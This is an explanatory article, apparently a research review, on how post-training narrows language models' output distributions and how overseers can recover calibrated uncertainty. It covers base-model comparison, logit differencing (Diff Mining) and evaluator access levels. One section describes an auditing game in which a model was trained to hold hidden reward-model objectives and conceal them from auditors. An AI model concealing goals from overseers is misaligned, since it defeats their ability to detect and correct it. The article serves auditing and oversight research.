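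Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles whose valid answers are all known. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised the share of valid answers the model found from 16 to 44 percent on causal puzzles, from 32 to 90 percent on spatial ones and from 10 to 61 percent on logical ones. The method estimates each answer's probability from its frequency in a group of samples, so it needs a way to recognize when two answers are the same. On the causal puzzles, the model found 33 to 44 percent of the answers with groups of 16 samples, depending on the cap on the scaled rewards, but only 26 to 35 percent with groups of 32.

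When ordinary reward maximization includes a KL penalty, the optimum still gives every answer some probability, so the paper's claim that collapse is inevitable even with the penalty is too strong.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes distribution matching as the remedy. For each group of attempts at a problem, the method gives each attempt a target share of the probability that rises with its reward, and penalizes the squared difference between the target shares and the model's own. The paper presents this as an approximation to forward KL. On hard optimization puzzles, solutions were scored by how close they came to the best known ones, and the method raised the score from 40.1 to 43.9 percent in text and from 38.4 to 43.1 percent with images.

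These gains in quality don't guarantee that the alternatives remain likely. The method calculates the model's shares from the average log-probability per token. If two equally good 500-token solutions differ by 0.01 on that average, their shares are almost equal and the penalty is close to zero. But the model is still $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely to produce one complete solution as the other. The matching also covers only attempts the model sampled, so it can't protect an answer that never comes up.

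### Changing the data

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model because its examples cover few topics. Springer, Advani and colleagues (*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, 2026) tried to avoid this by separating the choice of subject from the writing. They put short tags before passages in the pretraining text, giving details such as the topic, location and people involved. During fine-tuning, the model saw tags for each example answer, but the loss excluded almost all of them. The tags that the finished model writes before answering should therefore be about as varied as they were after pretraining.

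In the largest models, with 2.5 billion parameters, the average entropy of features such as a story's setting and genre was 8.56 before post-training. It fell to 6.88 with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 8.30 with tags, so tags prevented about 85 percent of the loss. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was almost identical, at 62.3 percent with tags and 62.4 without. But developers have to prepare for this method during pretraining. When the researchers introduced tags only at fine-tuning, most of the benefit disappeared. The method also preserves variety only in the features the tags describe.

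A developer who knows what the distribution should be can train toward it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* took four small models that had already been tuned and fine-tuned them on answers from three opinion surveys. It measured variety as the chance that two of a model's answers to the same question match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were too uniform. After about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. Smaller datasets could make answers more uniform. The fourth model started close to the human level, but its ratio rose as high as 2.22 before it recovered. On programming problems, two of the four models started with more varied answers than human programmers, and fine-tuning reduced that variety toward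 the human level.

The paper proves that this chance of a match, $C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2$, must approach the target as the model does:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

A model can have the right amount of variety in its answers and still assign them the wrong probabilities. For example, swapping the probabilities of A and B leaves the chance of a match at 0.435 but changes which answer the model favors. An overseer therefore has to check the answers as well as the variety. The target here is also a human population, so outputs that fit it well may differ from the base model's distribution and contain no information about the model's own uncertainty.

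### The case for sharp answers

Developers have good reasons to want a narrow distribution. Sharpening reduces the chance that a bad token ruins a long answer, and it can correct underconfidence in base models that reason. In distillation, forward KL works against sharpening by keeping the student's entropy above the teacher's, whereas reverse KL lets a small student concentrate on solutions it can carry out.

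But a model can learn one distribution and sample from another. Xie and colleagues suggest keeping a model calibrated in training and sharpening it only when it answers, with a lower temperature or a search over possible answers. In the four-answer example, the model can then always choose A while its logits still contain the original probabilities of B, C and D.

For long answers, lowering the temperature at each token is not exactly equivalent to sharpening whole answers. Xie and colleagues leave the idea to future work, so it is unclear how much accuracy a model would lose on hard reasoning problems. Lowering the temperature also helps only an overseer who can see the unsharpened probabilities. Someone who sees only the final answers would find them just as uniform as those of a model sharpened in training.

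### Making errors show up as disagreement

Much of this research measures accuracy or variety, and neither shows whether a monitor would catch more errors.

| Method | What it aims for | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-M and PPO-C | Better stated confidence | Calibration, AUC |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | New calibrated probabilities | Calibration, accuracy |
| Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning | New calibrated probabilities | Calibration, AUC, use with a threshold |
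| Inverse probability scaling | Probabilities proportional to reward | Variety, reward |
| Distribution matching | Probabilities that rise with reward | Solution quality, accuracy |
| Tagged training data | The variety of subjects in pretraining | Variety, accuracy |
| Fine-tuning on human answers | The variety of a human population | Variety |

In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) trained models to make their errors easier to detect. When they asked a tuned Llama 3 8B model each SQuAD question ten times, about 12 percent of its false answers were identical every time, so semantic entropy couldn't flag them.

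The researchers used two kinds of training. Supervised training used several paraphrases of each right answer. In DPO, the preferred response was a list of varied paraphrases and the rejected one was a list of near-repeats. All the paraphrases of an answer state the same fact, so neither method rewards the model for changing its answer. They expected the model to vary only its wording when it could answer reliably, and to vary the meaning too when it was guessing.

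The results partly support this. With the alarm threshold set so that 80 percent of correct answers passed, supervised diversity training cut the share of false answers that passed from 33.7 to 19.0 percent on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, and from 30.3 to 22.4 percent on SQuAD. The next table shows the AUC of semantic entropy, averaged over three models and three datasets, and accuracy on TriviaQA, averaged over the three models.

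| Training | AUC | TriviaQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 0.736 | 55.2 |
| Supervised, with paraphrases | 0.749 | 58.5 |
| DPO, with paraphrases | 0.746 | 65.8 |
| Both kinds with paraphrases | 0.761 | 58.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of question produced about half the gain from both kinds of diversity training together. The drop in TriviaQA accuracy also complicates the comparison, because a model that starts getting easy questions wrong may make errors that are easier to spot. Accuracy didn't fall with DPO, so that result avoids this problem, and its AUC is still 0.034 higher than without training.

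Raising the temperature or using other methods to sample more varied answers worked less well than fine-tuning, because randomness adds disagreement to correct answers as well as wrong ones. Fine-tuning also added some disagreement to correct answers, particularly on NQ-Open, where a question can have several correct answers and a model that gives different ones looks unsure.

Li and colleagues also report that disagreement among the tuned model's answers helps predict errors in the original model's answers. A developer could then leave the deployed model unchanged and use the tuned copy only as a monitor, so any loss of accuracy on questions like TriviaQA's would not affect users.

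## What can an overseer recover with the base model and full logits?

Training a copy of a model to make its errors easier to catch takes extra work, but the developer already has the base model for comparison. An overseer with access to both the base and tuned models can check the tuned model's confidence against the base model's, and can subtract the base model's logits from the tuned model's to find out what the model learned from tuning.

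### Borrowing the base model's confidence

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the base model usually being better calibrated than the tuned one. In the simpler of its two methods, BaseCal-ReEval, the tuned model writes an answer and the overseer feeds it to the base model. The confidence is the average probability the base model gives to the answer's tokens. In the four-answer example, the cubed model gives A a probability of 0.928, but the overseer would record the base model's 0.60.

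The average is harder to interpret for longer answers. If the base model gives an answer's three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the confidence is their average, 0.80, but the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.45. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long, but it also favors answers padded with predictable words.

BaseCal-ReEval requires running a second model on every answer. The other method, BaseCal-Proj, avoids this by training a small map that approximates the base model's final activations from the tuned model's. The base model's output layer then converts the approximated activations into probabilities. Duan repaired old probes with the same kind of map.

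Across five datasets and three model families, BaseCal's calibration error was on average 42.9 percent lower than that of the best other label-free methods. At that rate, an error of 0.20 would fall to about 0.11.

In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the base model only to choose a temperature for the tuned model's probabilities. They found that choosing the temperature that brings the tuned distribution closest to the base model's on unlabeled multiple-choice questions makes tuned models underconfident, because the two models sometimes choose different answers.

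Suppose the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, while the tuned model gives "no" a probability of 0.9. No temperature can make "yes" more likely than "no" in the tuned model, so the closest match to the base model is at infinite temperature, where each answer gets 0.5. If tuning taught the model something and its "no" is right 80 percent of the time, a confidence of 0.5 is much too low. Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of options, whenever the base model gives the tuned model's answer less than an equal share of the probability. The result doesn't always hold with three or more options, because the temperature also has to fit the other options. But when Luo and colleagues fitted a Yi model's temperature only on questions where the two models disagreed, it rose to a very high value.

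Their method, DACA, therefore ignores those questions when choosing the temperature, then applies the temperature to all questions. On MMLU, it reduced the tuned Gemma 3 12B's calibration error from 0.237 to 0.086. Ordinary temperature scaling, which needs labeled answers, reached 0.098. DACA fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, which helps because, as He and colleagues found, the best temperature differs between tasks. The reference can also be a different model's base version. With the pre-trained Gemma 3 12B as the reference, GPT-4o's calibration error on a set of medical exam questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070.

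Dropping the disagreements introduces a smaller bias, because agreement between the models is also evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a calibrated base model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.60 each and gets 60 right. If the tuned model gives the same answer on 80 of them, including 56 of the 60 right ones, the shared answers are right 70 percent of the time. DACA would still adjust the tuned model's confidence on those answers toward 0.60.

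The two approaches fail in different situations. If tuning has left the model equally confident about every question, a new temperature won't help a monitor choose which answers to send for review. BaseCal can, because it replaces the tuned model's confidence with the base model's. But BaseCal does worse when tuning has added knowledge. If the model learned during tuning that D is correct, the base model's probability of 0.05 for D would make a correct answer look like a guess. With a reasoning model, the overseer also has to decide whether to show the base model the reasoning, because a base model given an argument for A will probably assign A a high probability.

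### Subtracting one model's logits from the other's

The difference between the base and tuned models is more useful to an auditor than the base model's probabilities alone, because it shows what tuning changed. An auditor can't use the base probabilities to predict what the tuned model will do. D has a probability of 0.05 in the base model and 0.00054 after cubing, so the base figure overstates how often users see D by a factor of about 93.

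Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for this change in ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the tuning. They run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts. At each position $x$, they calculate the difference for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$\Delta_v(x) = z_v^{\text{tuned}}(x) - z_v^{\text{base}}(x)$$

They record the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position. After all 30,000 positions, they count how often each token made the top 100 and list the most frequent ones for the auditor. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a given token would be in the top 100 at 0.1 percent of positions by chance.

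The method can find changes in the tail of the distribution, which samples rarely show. Suppose that in a text about the weather, the base model gives the next token "chocolate" a probability of $10^{-8}$, and tuning raises its logit by 3. The token is now about 20 times as likely, but an auditor would still need about five million samples at that position to expect to see it once. With both sets of logits, the auditor can see the increase after running each model once.

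Sharpening adds some noise to these differences. If tuning only tripled the logits, the largest increases at each position would be for the tokens that were already most likely there. Most of these tokens change from one text to the next, while a topic learned in tuning tends to recur, so counting which tokens increase most over many positions helps separate the topic from the noise.

Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on versions of a small Qwen3 model trained on documents containing false claims about baking cakes, such as advice to use frozen butter. Some versions were also trained on ordinary text, up to twice the amount of cake text, which makes the topic harder to detect. They compared Diff Mining with Activation Difference Lens, which averages the differences between the base and trained models' activations and translates the result into tokens. Diff Mining found a larger share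 of relevant tokens at every mixture, even though it uses only logits. A GPT-5 agent that could question both models also guessed the training topic more accurately with Diff Mining's token list than with the other method's. The comparison covers only one topic and one small model.

The diluted models' lists often included pornographic words as well. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier tuning may have suppressed these words and that training on web text brought them back.

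The harder test used an auditing game that Marks and colleagues designed in 2025. They trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it further to hide them. Not every team of human auditors uncovered the hidden objective, even with tens of hours of work. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a public replication based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The table shows how often some of the listed tokens appeared in the top 100.

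| Token | Share of positions (%) | Related belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6 | The general subject of all 52 |
| Kotlin | 14.9 | They penalize nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| chocolate | 12.5 | They prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| aluminum | 12.0 | They like to see a chemical element's atomic number in parentheses |
| decimal | 10.8 | They prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |
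| XYZ | 10.4 | None apparent |
| for | 7.7 | None apparent |

These tokens point to a subject rather than a behavior. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to test the model on Kotlin code, but would still have to discover that nullable types were the issue. Having the list of beliefs also makes it easier to match tokens to them. "Math" and "Tech" count as successes here, but an auditor without the list might have overlooked them.

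The results also depend on the text the auditor uses. With multilingual text, the list filled with color words such as "verde" and "violet", which match another planted belief, that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a color word. Grade-school mathematics problems brought up "odds" and "probability", which match a belief about writing probabilities as odds. A behavior that appears only in unusual contexts could therefore stay hidden if the auditor's texts don't resemble those contexts. Diff Mining also can't reveal a bias that the earlier model already had, because subtraction cancels it.

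Diff Mining also detected a preference for cats that a model had picked up through subliminal learning. "Cats", "kitten" and "furry" were among the 11 most frequent tokens, so an auditor would not have needed to suspect anything about animals in advance. Another model had learned to play a guessing game without ever saying the secret word, "smile". "Smile" wasn't among the top 20 tokens, but "selfies" and "photographs" were.

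When tuning has taught a model several things, a single list mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorization, which groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false claims about both cakes and Python comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the artificial training documents.

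An older method, logit difference amplification, uses the same subtraction to generate text. At each step, it adds a multiple α of the difference to the tuned model's logits, so behaviors that tuning introduced appear more often. The method has trouble with very improbable tokens. Raising the probability of "chocolate" in the weather example to 1 percent would take an α of about 3.6. Amplifying every other difference by that much may turn the text into nonsense before the behavior appears. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it doesn't generate text.

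### Who can see the numbers

These methods need different kinds of access.

| Method | From the base model | From the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| BaseCal-ReEval | Probabilities of the tokens in a given answer | The answer's text |
| BaseCal-Proj | Output layer, plus activations to fit the map | Final activations |
| DACA | Probabilities of the answer options | Probabilities of the answer options |
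| Diff Mining | All logits on chosen text | All logits on the same text |

Anyone can apply these methods to a model with public weights if its developer also released the base model. For closed models, outsiders depend on what the provider returns, and providers now return less than they used to.

OpenAI does not offer log-probabilities for its most capable models. According to its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests can include log-probabilities or a custom temperature only when reasoning is switched off. Developers can switch it off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature, so an auditor can't raise the temperature to look for rare answers. The November entry for GPT-6.2 doesn't mention log-probabilities.

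Where users can switch reasoning off, the log-probabilities come from a mode that they may not use in practice. Li and colleagues found that confidence before reasoning can differ sharply from confidence after it. The log-probabilities may also be incomplete. In an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that they could get the log-probability of the sampled token from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Requests for two or more candidates per token failed at first, although one user later got 20 from GPT-5.4.

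Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on its cloud platform, then withdrew them from its 3.X models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. Gemini 3 also returned them at first, but users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that their requests had suddenly started to fail. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), a reply described it as intended behavior for all 3.X models but didn't cover Gemini 4.

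Neither OpenAI's guide nor the forum reply gives a reason, but an obvious one is that the log-probabilities that help an outsider audit a model also help a rival copy it. The subliminal-learning experiments showed that a student model needs far less data when it learns from full distributions instead of sampled text. Log-probabilities can also reveal details of a model's design, such as the length of its activation vectors.

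One way out is to give the numbers to auditors but not to the public. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for external evaluators:

| Level | Access to the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sampling, including from training checkpoints and versions without safety training; written reasoning | At least 20 business days |
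| AL2 | Also log-probabilities, fine-tuning and control over sampling | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also all logits, activations and gradients | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could offer AL2 today with little security risk. An interface can return log-probabilities while the weights stay on the company's servers, and contracts can forbid evaluators to share what they receive. Log-probabilities also make estimates more precise for the same number of samples, which partly makes up for short evaluations like that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where outside evaluators had a week at most. As far as they could tell from public information, no outside evaluator had yet tested AL3 on a closed model.

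Diff Mining needs AL3 because it compares logits across the whole vocabulary. AL2 might not be enough even for BaseCal-ReEval, which needs the base model's probabilities for text that another model wrote. Charnock and colleagues define log-probability access as covering the tokens a model outputs.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes rules on this kind of access. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

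That chapter applies to the most advanced models. Its English text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model. This includes activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate", and companies must weigh the risks to the model's security. External evaluators are entitled to the same access. A company does not need external evaluators if the model is similar to one it has already found safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The chapter describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

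Charnock and colleagues think that AL1, which doesn't include log-probabilities, is the minimum that counts as appropriate access under the Code. A company could therefore argue that it has complied without showing an evaluator any probabilities. But its report to the EU's AI Office must describe the access it gave, so the regulator can see who received logits. For monitoring after release, the chapter requires access to the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures, but does not mention logits.

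The chapter's provisions on evaluator access don't mention base models either. The version with the fewest safety measures is typically a "helpful-only" model, which has still gone through post-training and may have an output distribution just as sharp as the released model's. An auditor who wanted the base model would have to persuade the company that adequate access includes it.
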